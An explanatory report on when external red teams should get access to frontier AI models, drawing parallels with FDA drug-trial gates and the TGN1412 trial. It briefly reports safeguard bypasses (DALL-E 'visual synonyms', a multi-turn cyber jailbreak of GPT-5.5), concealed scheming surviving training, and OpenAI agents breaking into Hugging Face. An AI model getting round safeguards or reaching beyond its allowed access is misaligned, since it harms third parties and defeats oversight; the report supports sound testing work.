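# Readiness criteria for external red-team access to frontier AI models

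## What external testers do and why readiness matters

In external red teaming of frontier AI, people outside a company try to make its newest AI models misbehave, usually before the public can use them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The few external evaluators who do this testing work for government institutes, non-profit research groups, specialist firms and universities. The developer gives them access for a few days or weeks, they report what they found, and the developer weighs the findings when deciding whether and how to release the model. A readiness criterion is a condition that should hold before a round of testing starts. It might require that the testers have a list of the faults the developer already knows about.

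Red teaming is testing that deliberately tries to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. For example, red teamers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that people can talk to aloud, would sometimes imitate the user's own voice without being asked, which a fraudster could exploit. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI used the red teamers' data to build safeguards and a test that detects when the model drifts from its preset voices.

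### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then uses post-training to turn the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. During this process, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and internal teams test them. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, described the usual order of this internal work. Staff first do a capability assessment to check whether the model crosses a threshold that the company has tied to severe harm, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, which the Forum calls mitigations, and then does a mitigation assessment to check whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The release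 candidate is the checkpoint that the developer intends to deploy, together with its safeguards.

External testers can start work at almost any point on this path. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default it offers testers models that are meant for the public or ready for production, and it gives deeper access when a test requires it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models before and after release. It would like to test at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when a model in training outperforms the previous best model, or when a developer connects a released model to a new tool. A few evaluators now work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

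Internal teams nearly always start before external testers. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's own staff first decide what to test, because they have seen the early results and know how the model was developed. External testers then expand or refine those priorities.

### The entry gate and the release gate

The entry gate is the decision, based on readiness criteria, to start, delay or narrow a round of testing. It depends on whether people would learn enough from testing now to justify the testers' time. The release gate is the later decision on whether the developer may deploy the model. The two are easy to confuse because they draw on much of the same evidence.

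A model can be ready for external testing but unfit for release. Early outside testing is especially important for models with alarming abilities. Conversely, a small update to a model already on the market may be safe to ship but hardly worth two weeks of an expert team's time. Meeting the readiness criteria is therefore no evidence that a model is safe. Even the external test that follows cannot certify a model as safe, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, because the science of evaluation is still too immature.

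Software testers have long used entry criteria. ASTQB's *Test Planning*, study material from an American board that certifies testers, defines these as the preconditions for an activity, which differ with the objective of the test. Work that starts without meeting them will probably be harder, slower, more expensive and riskier. Some organisations publish their lists. NHSBSA's *Entry Criteria*, from a British health-service body, requires staff to agree what the software should do and document what it depends on before any test phase begins. Drug regulators also set conditions for each phase of a trial.

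The case for an entry gate in frontier AI rests mostly on the scarcity of skilled testers and their time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work, and that people who combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology are rarer still. Ahmad and colleagues say that human red teaming takes a lot of time and money. UK AISI estimates that light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard tests, which include some manual effort, take one to two weeks. The deepest tier, with full expert red teaming and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks.

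Those tiers already include a kind of entry gate. A worrying or surprising result in the light tests triggers the standard tests, and a large jump in capability or a worrying standard result triggers the deepest ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) similarly suggested, in an April report on capability assessments, that better automated tests could identify concerning models before anyone begins more resource-intensive work. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute advises evaluators to ask, before testing, which decision the test will inform and which results would change it.

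The main weakness of using light tests to decide when to call in experts is the risk of a false negative, where a light test misses a dangerous ability and the experts never test for it. UK AISI treats how far light tests can replace heavy ones as an open scientific question.

### Readiness depends on the purpose of the test

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure how well the protections around it hold. Testers need different things from the developer for each, and a model that is ready for one kind of test may be useless for the other.

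When biologists test how far a model could help a novice make a pathogen, they learn little about what it knows if it refuses their questions. Developers therefore sometimes supply a helpful-only version, with the refusals removed. OpenAI gave one to a panel of experts before it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a beginner. This kind of testing hardly depends on the final filters, so it can start before they exist.

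Testers checking a safeguard need a version of the model that has it in place. Red teamers testing one of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators got past its block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the block before deploying the system. The testers could not have found this weakness in a version without the block. The Frontier Model Forum lists a model with representative safeguards among the needs of adversarial testing, but suggests that a version with limited safety training may help in open-ended tests of capability.

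(Usage varies, and this can confuse. OpenAI now keeps "red teaming" for stress tests of safeguards and has another name for the biologists' exercise, while UK AISI counts experts who probe either capabilities or safeguards as red teamers.)

Ahmad and colleagues match four versions of a model to what testers can and cannot get from them. In condensed form:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they will miss |
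|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint without safeguards | First signs of new abilities, in time to influence post-training | The full extent of those abilities, and the safety of the product |
| Checkpoint with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and what post-training has added | The safety of the product |
| Pre-release model with model-level and system-level safeguards | How some of the filters around the model perform | Possibly the policing of accounts and the response to misuse |
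| Released product | How the whole system performs for real users | The chance to act before users have access |

Using an early checkpoint for the capability tests in the first row can give misleading results, because a model without post-training is hard to use and tends to show less than it could do. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that findings from early testing may lead to no action if the next version has better abilities or new safeguards. A helpful-only version of a late checkpoint avoids much of this, but they note that such non-standard models may not exist unless the developer sets aside engineers to make them.

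Testers also need a suitable harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions during a test. OpenAI's own cyber tests of GPT-5.5 produced better results with a harness that preserved important context as a task grew longer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also cites a UK AISI test in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the top budget. A team with a poor harness or a small budget can therefore report a reassuringly low score that understates the model's abilities. The harness also matters when testers attack safeguards. UK AISI's experts built a custom one that carried a single bypass from turn to turn, and it got GPT-5.5 to answer every category of malicious cyber query that they tried from OpenAI's set.

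Some external evaluators only want to repeat a developer's own test or compare two models. To repeat a test, they need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes are often difficult to supply. A comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models.

UK AISI asks for the helpful-only version of the model, the version that will ship, safeguards that testers can switch on and off, and the means to train the model further. This makes sense for an institute that wants to judge both how dangerous the model's underlying abilities are and how well the safeguards keep users from reaching them. For a smaller team studying one question, demanding all of this before starting would be too much.

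### No full set of entry criteria exists

As far as the public record shows in December 2026, no frontier developer or standards body has published a full set of entry criteria for external red teaming, and no law contains one. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that its report described current practice because prescribed standards did not yet exist. OpenAI's 2026 guidance covers how to design and report a test, but not when to begin one.

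*Best Practice* (2026) offers third-party evaluators guidance from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers automated tests and expressly excludes red teaming and safeguard testing.

Formal standards are further off. ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, registered a project on red teaming AI in April 2025, and DIN's entry in the German standards catalogue, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still lists it as planned. ISO has a working draft of a companion document on text-generating systems. The American standards agency NIST has proposed a general standard for AI testing, but does not expect it to make specific recommendations on methods.

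Existing rules mostly concern what a tester should receive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. They also cite AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for what is being tested. In the United States, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits cover compliance, and a company could pass one without considering whether a given checkpoint was worth a red team's time.

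### Five candidate conditions

Practice in other fields suggests three preconditions: the model has passed its internal evaluations, the developer has fixed the known failure classes (types of bad behaviour it has already found and can describe), and the testers have the documentation. Recent AI cases suggest two more, a contained test environment and enough time, and all five are more complicated than they sound.

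Requiring a model to "pass" internal evaluations before outsiders can test it would exclude the cases that matter most. A model that scores high on a test of dangerous capability has in one sense failed, but the Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models that approach or reach a threshold. A workable rule would instead require the developer to finish the relevant internal tests and share the results. This rule is an inference from these sources and appears in none of them.

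The argument for fixing known failures first is that testers should not spend time rediscovering them. The Forum instead suggests giving adversarial testers a record of known vulnerabilities "to avoid redundant effort", which requires no repairs. Repairs can also hide problems. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues that repeated corrections during training may remove the visible signs of bad reasoning and leave the cause in place. External testers who see only the corrected model would then miss the evidence. But a fault that breaks half of all test runs will obscure the other results, however well the developer has described it.

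Documentation is the least disputed of the five. OpenAI's instructions to red teamers can include a model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards and the risks to look at first. UK AISI also wants regular technical discussions and the developer's internal results, so that it can calibrate its own. Sharing priorities could make testing somewhat less independent, because testers may focus on the risks the developer lists. OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions to people looking for new kinds of risk.

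A contained environment is one that the model under test cannot get out of. Containment protects everyone else from the model, whereas the security covered in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) mainly protects the model from theft, leaks and tampering while outsiders use it. Containment became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. The environment must also work properly. OpenAI lists missing files and unreliable tools among the common reasons a capable model fails a task.

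Testers have less control over time than over any other condition of their access. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements that gave testers no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. Longer access lets evaluators design tests for the specific model, fix them and rerun them, but it also takes up the developer's staff time and can conflict with the release date. UK AISI tries to save days by writing, reviewing and approving its tests, and even drafting its report, before it receives the model. It has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one that will be released, but how similar the proxy must be remains an open question.

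## What must be shown before each phase of a drug trial

Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must meet the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), usually cited as 21 CFR Part 312. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these requirements. The company or institution that takes responsibility for a trial is its sponsor, and the doctors who run it are the investigators. An ethics board (formally, an institutional review board) looks after the participants' rights and welfare.

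Trials of a new drug generally go through three phases, which can overlap. In phase 1, generally 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients become the first people to take the drug, and investigators study how their bodies handle it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, usually no more than several hundred patients with the disease take the drug, so that investigators can test whether it works and find the common short-term side effects. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people. Its results must be sufficient for the FDA to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, and must support adequate instructions for doctors on how to use it.

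FDA reviewers check the safety and rights of participants in every phase of a drug trial. From phase 2, they also judge whether the science is good enough to show if the drug works. The FDA can therefore stop a phase 3 trial for poor design alone, but a poorly designed phase 1 trial can go ahead as long as it is safe.

### What the application contains

The sponsor first sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. Much of it covers animal and laboratory tests, which must provide enough evidence to support the sponsor's conclusion that the trial is reasonably safe. Depending on the drug, the evidence covers the effects of single and repeated doses, harm to reproduction and a developing fetus, and special tests for inhaled drugs and drugs applied to the skin. For each study that mainly supports the safety of the trial, the FDA requires a full table of the data as well as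 a summary. The sponsor must also name the people who evaluated the results and decided it was safe to begin, and say where inspectors can find the records.

The manufacturing section describes what is in the drug, how the company makes it and checks each batch for identity, strength, quality and purity. The sponsor must show that the drug will stay stable for the planned length of the trial, so a very short trial needs little stability data. The FDA expects the manufacturing process to change during development and does not ask for final specifications until the end. When the company moves from a small pilot batch to larger production, it sends the agency updated information.

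A protocol is the plan for one study. In phase 1 it can be an outline that gives the approximate number of participants, the people investigators will exclude for safety and the plan for setting doses. Only the parts critical to safety, such as blood tests and checks of vital signs, need detail. Protocols for phases 2 and 3 must describe every aspect of the study, including any control group and the steps that will reduce bias. They should also include plans for possible problems, such as rules for when patients who do not respond may switch to another treatment.

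The investigator's brochure summarises what the sponsor knows about the drug for the doctors running the trial. It describes the drug's effects in animals and, where known, in people, and lists the side effects to expect and the precautions to take. It is the nearest equivalent to the list of known faults that an AI red team might ask for. The sponsor must give the brochure to every investigator before the trial begins and pass on new findings as they arrive. Each investigator signs a form confirming, among other things, that they have read and understood it.

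An application also covers any earlier human experience with the drug, including whether any country has withdrawn it over safety or effectiveness. How much the sponsor must submit depends on how new the drug is, how much other researchers have studied it, what risks they suspect and which phase comes next. The FDA can waive a requirement if the sponsor shows that it is unnecessary or proposes another way to achieve its purpose, provided that participants would face no significant and unreasonable risk.

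### The 30-day review and the clinical hold

The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects or gives permission sooner. A sponsor can therefore start a trial without ever getting a yes. In practice, silence makes people nervous. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States*, the report of a roundtable in March 2026, some trial sites refuse to start without word from the FDA, and companies have to defend the missing letter to their investors. (Congress created the foundation, a non-profit, to support the FDA's scientific work.)

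Each study also needs an ethics board's approval, and neither the board nor the FDA can substitute for the other. In the application, the sponsor commits to having a board review and approve each study and to having the investigators report proposed changes to the board.

If the FDA objects, it issues a clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one. Nobody may receive the drug in a delayed trial. In a suspended trial, no new participants may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their safety.

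The FDA can hold a phase 1 trial on any of these grounds:

- Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators lack the training and experience to run the study.
- The investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application lacks the information that reviewers need to assess the risks.
- The trial is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and it shuts out patients who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. (Some exceptions apply.)

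In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also put a trial on hold if its plan is clearly unable to meet its stated objectives. The grounds on missing information and on the brochure are important because they put the burden of proof on the sponsor. The FDA can impose a hold without showing that a drug is dangerous if the documents leave reviewers unable to tell or would mislead the doctors.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. After ordering one, it has 30 days to explain the hold in writing. Once the sponsor has sent a complete response, the FDA has another 30 days to answer, but this time the trial stays on hold until the FDA notifies the sponsor that it can proceed, even if the deadline passes.

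Even without an order to stop, a sponsor that decides its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must end the studies that create the risk as soon as possible, and within five working days at most.

### Choosing the first dose

Animal results also limit how much of the drug the first volunteers can take. The usual method comes from the FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), which covers trials in healthy adults. The FDA still listed this guidance as final in August 2026.

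For each animal species, the sponsor first finds the highest dose that caused no significant increase in adverse effects compared with untreated animals. Toxicologists call this the "no observed adverse effect level". An effect that matters biologically counts as adverse even if it is not statistically significant. Suppose the no observed adverse effect level in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

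The next step is to convert the rat dose to a human one. Giving people the same 50 mg/kg would probably be too much, because small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones do. Freireich and colleagues in 1966 and Schein and colleagues in 1970 found that the toxic doses of cancer drugs in different species matched well when they measured the dose per square metre of body surface. To turn mg/kg into mg per square metre, the FDA multiplies by 6 for a rat and by 37 for an adult human. The human equivalent of the rat dose is therefore:

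50 mg/kg × 6/37 ≈ 8.1 mg/kg

(Later analyses of the same cancer drugs found that a slightly different scaling fitted better. The FDA kept body surface partly because it gives a lower and so safer starting dose.)

Sponsors usually test at least two species, and each gives its own human equivalent dose. By default, they use the lowest. If dogs in this example gave 5 mg/kg, the sponsor would continue with 5 instead of 8.1. Sponsors can depart from this default when one species is clearly a better guide to human risk, which is common with antibodies and other biological drugs that hardly bind to anything in a rat. Even then, a bad result in another species can determine which dose they use. The FDA describes a drug for which the rat was the more relevant animal, but the calculation used the dog because dogs had developed heart damage that doctors could not have monitored in people.

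Finally, the sponsor divides by a safety factor, normally at least 10:

8.1 mg/kg ÷ 10 ≈ 0.8 mg/kg

For a volunteer who weighs 60 kg, that is roughly 49 mg. The safety factor allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the animals or absorb more of the drug. It also covers harms that are hard to detect in animals, such as severe headaches or disturbed vision. Worrying findings in animals are a reason to use a larger factor, and long experience with similar drugs may justify a smaller one.

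The result is a maximum for the first dose, and the sponsor can start lower. The method does not cover how fast to raise the dose afterwards. It also depends on animals reacting roughly as people do, an assumption that failed disastrously in 2006 with an antibody called TGN1412.

Starting too low is also a problem, because volunteers take a drug at doses from which investigators learn little. Sponsors traditionally start drugs that act on the immune system at the lowest dose they expect to have any biological effect. In 2024 the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, a non-profit research group, found that this often gave starting doses too low to treat anyone, followed by a long and costly series of dose increases.

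### Longer dosing needs longer animal studies

How long people can take a new drug depends on how long animals have taken it. The rule comes from *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (European Medicines Agency, 2009), on which the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed. The FDA issues its own edition as guidance, so sponsors in the United States may propose another approach.

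The basic package is a repeated-dose study in two species of mammal, one of which is not a rodent. These are the minimum lengths:

| Longest dosing in the human trial | Rodent study | Non-rodent study |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks to 6 months | As long as the trial | As long as the trial |
| More than 6 months | 6 months | 9 months (6 is acceptable in the EU) |

A sponsor that has dosed animals for one month can dose people for up to one month, and it needs three-month animal studies before it can run a three-month trial. For trials longer than six months, the animal studies don't have to match the trial's length. A six-month rodent study and a nine-month non-rodent study can support a trial that lasts for years.

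In some circumstances, a sponsor can begin a trial longer than three months with three months of animal data, while the longer animal studies are still under way. It must have the complete results of those studies before anyone in the trial takes the drug for more than three months, though the guideline relaxes this a little for serious diseases. The sponsor can therefore start sooner without reducing the protection of early participants.

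Other tests become necessary as more people take the drug or take it for longer. Before the first human dose, the sponsor generally checks for effects on the heart and circulation, the nervous system and breathing. One test for gene mutations is enough for a trial of single doses. A trial of repeated doses also requires a test for chromosome damage, and the full set of genetic tests must be complete before phase 2. Before phase 3, the sponsor needs a study of male fertility and information on the effects of an overdose. Cancer studies in animals can usually wait until the sponsor applies to sell the drug, unless there is a particular reason to worry.

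Sponsors can do much less testing beforehand if they want to learn only a little from a human trial. In a microdose trial, each participant might receive a total of 100 micrograms, provided this is no more than a hundredth of the highest harmless dose in animals and no more than a hundredth of the dose at which the drug starts to act. Sponsors then need only a single-dose toxicity study in one species and no tests for genetic damage. Such a trial can show where the drug goes in the body, but not how much of it people tolerate.

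The requirements rise again before a drug can be sold, because far more people will take it and their doctors will watch them less closely than in a trial. Two weeks of animal dosing supports a two-week trial, but a company needs a month of dosing to sell the drug for two weeks' use.

M3(R2) allows sponsors to shorten, postpone or leave out particular studies, case by case, for advanced cancer and other serious diseases that lack an effective treatment.

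### Moving to phase 2 and phase 3

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, phase 1 should yield enough information about how the drug behaves in the body to let researchers design well-controlled phase 2 studies. No phase 1 score qualifies a drug for phase 2, and the sponsor decides when it has enough information. The sponsor then submits a protocol for the new study to the FDA and gets approval from the ethics board, in either order. If the original application is still in effect, the sponsor does not have to wait another 30 days. The FDA does not have to approve the move to phase 2, but it can order a hold at any time.

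Sponsors follow the same steps for phase 3, which should start only after preliminary evidence suggests that the drug works. Because these trials are so large, the FDA also offers an end-of-phase-2 meeting. The FDA and the sponsor discuss whether it is safe to proceed, whether the phase 3 plan is sound and what else the sponsor will need for its marketing application. At least a month before the meeting, the sponsor should send material that includes summaries of the first two phases, the phase 3 protocols and plans for any further animal studies.

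Part 312 gives avoiding wasted time and money as one reason for the end-of-phase 2 meeting, and advises holding it before the sponsor commits major resources to phase 3. The sponsor has to ask for the meeting, and scheduling it should not delay the trial. The FDA records what the two sides agree. If the sponsor then runs its studies accordingly, the agency presumes that their design and objectives are good enough for approval, unless a significant scientific development changes that.

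The FDA can also propose to end a programme in phase 2 or 3 if it finds convincing evidence that the drug does not work. It cannot do so for this reason in phase 1, when nobody expects proof that the drug works.

### How many drugs get through

Ken Getz, who studies drug development, presented figures in May 2025 on how often drugs move from one phase to the next. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reproduces them:

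| Step | 1999–2004 | 2014–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 64% | 63% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 39% | 31% |
| Phase 3 to an application for approval | 66% | 58% |

Multiplying the recent rates together suggests that about 11% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach an application for approval, compared with about 16% in the earlier period. The foundation describes success rates as steady over two decades, which is true of phase 1 but hard to reconcile with the other two rows.

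Nearly half of the losses come in phase 2, more than in any other phase. Phase 2 is the first proper test of whether a drug works. Animal studies and phase 1 trials mainly test whether people can take the drug safely, and a safe drug may still be ineffective. The low phase 2 success rate therefore shows that a drug can meet every condition for starting a trial and still have a poor chance of success, not that the earlier gates failed.

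The percentages include drugs that sponsors dropped for any reason, whether the drug did not work, caused harm, ran out of funding or fell behind a competitor, so they are not FDA pass rates. They also start at phase 1, which leaves out every drug that never got through the first application. Judging whether that application's requirements are too strict would require knowing how the rejected drugs would have done in people, and that evidence does not exist because those trials never took place.

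### The case for lighter gates

Before the 30-day review, a sponsor typically spends 12 to 18 months on animal and laboratory safety studies while also preparing its manufacturing data. The Reagan-Udall Foundation puts the average time from the first human trial to an application for approval at nine years, and the cost of bringing a treatment to market at more than $2 billion. That sum includes spending on drugs that failed, and much of it pays for the trials themselves, so it is a poor measure of what it costs to meet the requirements for starting each phase.

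Companies also do more than the rules require. A small firm may depend on its first human results to raise money, so to avoid a hold it sends everything a reviewer might want. Reviewers sometimes ask for more than they need and rarely tell a company to send less. Participants at the roundtable described sponsors that ran long animal studies in two species only because an earlier application for a similar drug had included them.

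Holds also cause long delays. In one set of applications for cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, manufacturing problems accounted for 21% of the holds and took six months on average to resolve. One participant described a trial in children in which the FDA insisted on a higher starting dose than the sponsor had proposed. Some of the children in later groups had reversible side effects, and the programme was then on hold for nearly a year. The foundation uses the story to argue for clear, published criteria on dosing. The story is weaker support for loosening the requirements, since the sponsor had wanted to be more careful than the regulator.

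The roundtable's main proposal was to match the paperwork to the risk. Reviewers would look at how ill the participants are and how well scientists understand the drug. A familiar type of drug would need only a streamlined application, even in healthy volunteers. A drug with known severe side effects would get a case-by-case review if the volunteers were healthy, but a streamlined one if they had a life-threatening disease and no good treatment. The FDA might finish reviewing simple cases, such as microdose trials, in 14 days. A specialist team would handle the most novel drugs.

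The foundation offers its grid of risks only as an illustration. Oddly, for patients with a severely debilitating disease, a drug with known severe side effects would get a lighter review than a novel drug for which animal tests are a good guide. Some participants also warned that a complicated scheme for sorting drugs could be more rigid than the present system.

These proposals come largely from people with an interest in faster trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, funded the meeting and helped run it, though patient groups, universities and regulators also took part.

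Australia already has a much lighter system at the national level. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the sponsor tells the national regulator that it intends to run a trial, and the regulator does not assess any data at that point. A human research ethics committee reviews the science instead, along with the ethics.

The notification scheme is popular with companies. Between 2006 and 2020, early-stage studies rose from 9% to 40% of the trials in Australia, and the number of new phase 1 cancer trials went from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022. The scheme is not the only reason, because Australia also has more centralised ethics review and quicker enrolment. These figures also don't measure whether volunteers are as safe in Australia as in the United States. The foundation notes that Australia's committees have enough expert staff to judge laboratory and animal evidence. A country that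 copied the notification form without such committees would have a much weaker check before trials begin.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has accepted much of this criticism but has so far left the core of the regulation alone. As of June 2026, the provision on the 30-day wait had not changed since the agency issued it in 1987. The FDA had last amended the provisions on an application's contents in 2002 and those on clinical holds in 2009. Recent changes concern how sponsors and reviewers apply these rules.

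In September 2025 the agency adopted a new version of the international guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), under which researchers should concentrate on the data and procedures that matter most for safety and reliable results. In January 2026 it relaxed its manufacturing expectations for cell and gene therapies, whose makers do not have to meet full commercial production standards before phase 2 or 3. In March it issued draft guidance on replacing some animal tests with newer methods.

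A larger package came on June 22, 2026, as part of a government initiative called Operation TrialBlazer. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) lists a web page that gathers the requirements for phase 1, a contact centre for questions and a clearer explanation of the manufacturing data that a first trial needs. The agency estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only what is appropriate to the phase. If that is right, much of the burden came from confusion about the rules, and the FDA can remove that part without lowering any standard. The agency has also proposed an optional notification route, similar to Australia's, for some phase 1 trials where relevant evidence already exists.

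The most ambitious change is a pilot that the FDA launched on September 15, with applications open until October 30 (FDA, 2026). At present, sponsors assemble the whole application before the review begins. In the pilot, they send each part as soon as it is ready, and FDA staff comment along the way. Karim Mikhail, who heads the FDA's centre for biological products, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that animal data usually come first, then manufacturing data, and last the clinical protocol, which depends on both. The formal 30-day review period starts only when the final part arrives. Mikhail expects the pilot to reveal problems earlier and reduce the risk of a hold at the end. He presents it as a response to foreign competition, since phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States but take nine months in China.

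Sponsors in the pilot work with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a contract research firm, which advises on the application and checks its data before it goes to the FDA. The institution's role has drawn the most questions. An institution that helps to prepare an application may find it hard to judge it strictly. In August, pharmaceutical industry groups asked for clearer guidance on the role, according to *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), from the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical products, opposes the pilot as first proposed but accepts that such partnerships could improve applications.

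The MRCT Center (2026), a clinical trials research centre, thought the idea worth testing. It advised the FDA to treat the first group of drugs explicitly as a stress test of the process and, before starting, to publish the details of how the institutions would review applications. In November the acting FDA commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said there was significant public interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

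## Drug trials that went wrong or skipped a step

A gate can fail because people skip it, pass it on evidence that does not measure the relevant risk, or pass it properly and then ignore what happens once testing has begun. Drug research has well-documented examples of all three. Two are first trials in healthy volunteers, in London in 2006 and in Rennes in 2016, which met the formal requirements but still seriously harmed participants.

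### TGN1412 (London, 2006)

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, white blood cells that help run the immune system. T cells normally need two signals to multiply, one of them through a surface molecule called CD28. TGN1412 bound to an unusual part of CD28 and activated the cells without the other signal. In animals, this mainly increased the T cells that restrain the immune system, so the developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

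*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reviews the evidence TeGenero had before the trial. The antibody bound poorly to CD28 in rodents, so the company relied on monkeys, whose CD28 it believed to be identical to the human molecule. Monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg/kg for four weeks. Some of their cytokines, the chemical messengers that drive inflammation, rose moderately, but none of the animals fell ill. Tests on human white blood cells revealed no danger either, and regulators in Britain and Germany approved the trial.

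TeGenero derived the first dose from the monkey results. *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, by Jennifer Sims of the drug company AstraZeneca, later retraced the steps. The harmless dose in monkeys, 50 mg/kg, converts to 16 mg/kg in people. The usual tenfold safety factor would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero divided by 160 instead, which gave 0.1 mg/kg, a 500th of what the monkeys had tolerated.

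On the morning of March 13, 2006, the contract research company Parexel gave six healthy men this dose in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital. Two others received salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*, by Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men, reports that the infusions started 10 minutes apart, so the eighth began 70 minutes after the first. Severe headaches typically began about an hour after a dose, and Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already showing ill effects when the last one received the drug. Within 90 minutes of their infusions, all six men given the drug were having a violent inflammatory reaction. Waiting two hours after the first man's dose would probably have confined the harm to him.

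Over the next day the men's lungs and kidneys began to fail and their blood stopped clotting properly. Eight hours after the infusions, their lymphocytes (the group of white blood cells that includes T cells) had fallen to about 3% of the normal starting level. The doctors on site did not know this because, under the trial's protocol, the blood samples went to a laboratory elsewhere. All six men went into intensive care. Two needed machines to support their organs, one for 8 days and the other for 16. Everyone survived, but one man lost his toes and some of his fingers, the NZ Herald reported.

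Britain's medicines regulator found some faults in the trial, including poor medical records and a doctor without the right qualifications, but nothing wrong with how the drug was made or given that could explain the reaction. It concluded that the drug had acted in people in a way not predicted by "apparently adequate pre-clinical testing" (quoted in AnimalResearch.info's *Investigations into adverse incidents during clinical trials of TGN1412*). An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff then decided that the antibody had worked as designed, but far too strongly. According to *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, from the news service Science Business, the group saw an inherent hazard in drugs tailored to a human target, because such drugs have weaker effects in other animals.

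Scientists still give different reasons for the monkeys' mild response. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of methods for predicting human doses, points to how CD28 is distributed among human and monkey T cells. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, says researchers probably underestimated the role of the antibody's tail, which attaches to other cells. Whatever the reason, the required studies measured how much TGN1412 a monkey could tolerate, but the danger was how strongly human T cells would respond, which more monkeys or a longer monkey study would not have revealed.

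A better test on human cells might have predicted the reaction to TGN1412 before its phase I trial. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes a test in which researchers fixed the antibody in place before adding human white blood cells. The cells released large amounts of cytokines and multiplied profusely.

### A first dose based on the smallest expected effect

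Sims shows that a different calculation, from data on the drug's target, would have led to a far lower first dose. At 0.1 mg/kg, a 70 kg man receives 7 mg of antibody. Spread through 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that is a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. TGN1412 occupies half of the available CD28 at 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so the share it occupies at the higher concentration is roughly:

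18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 0.91

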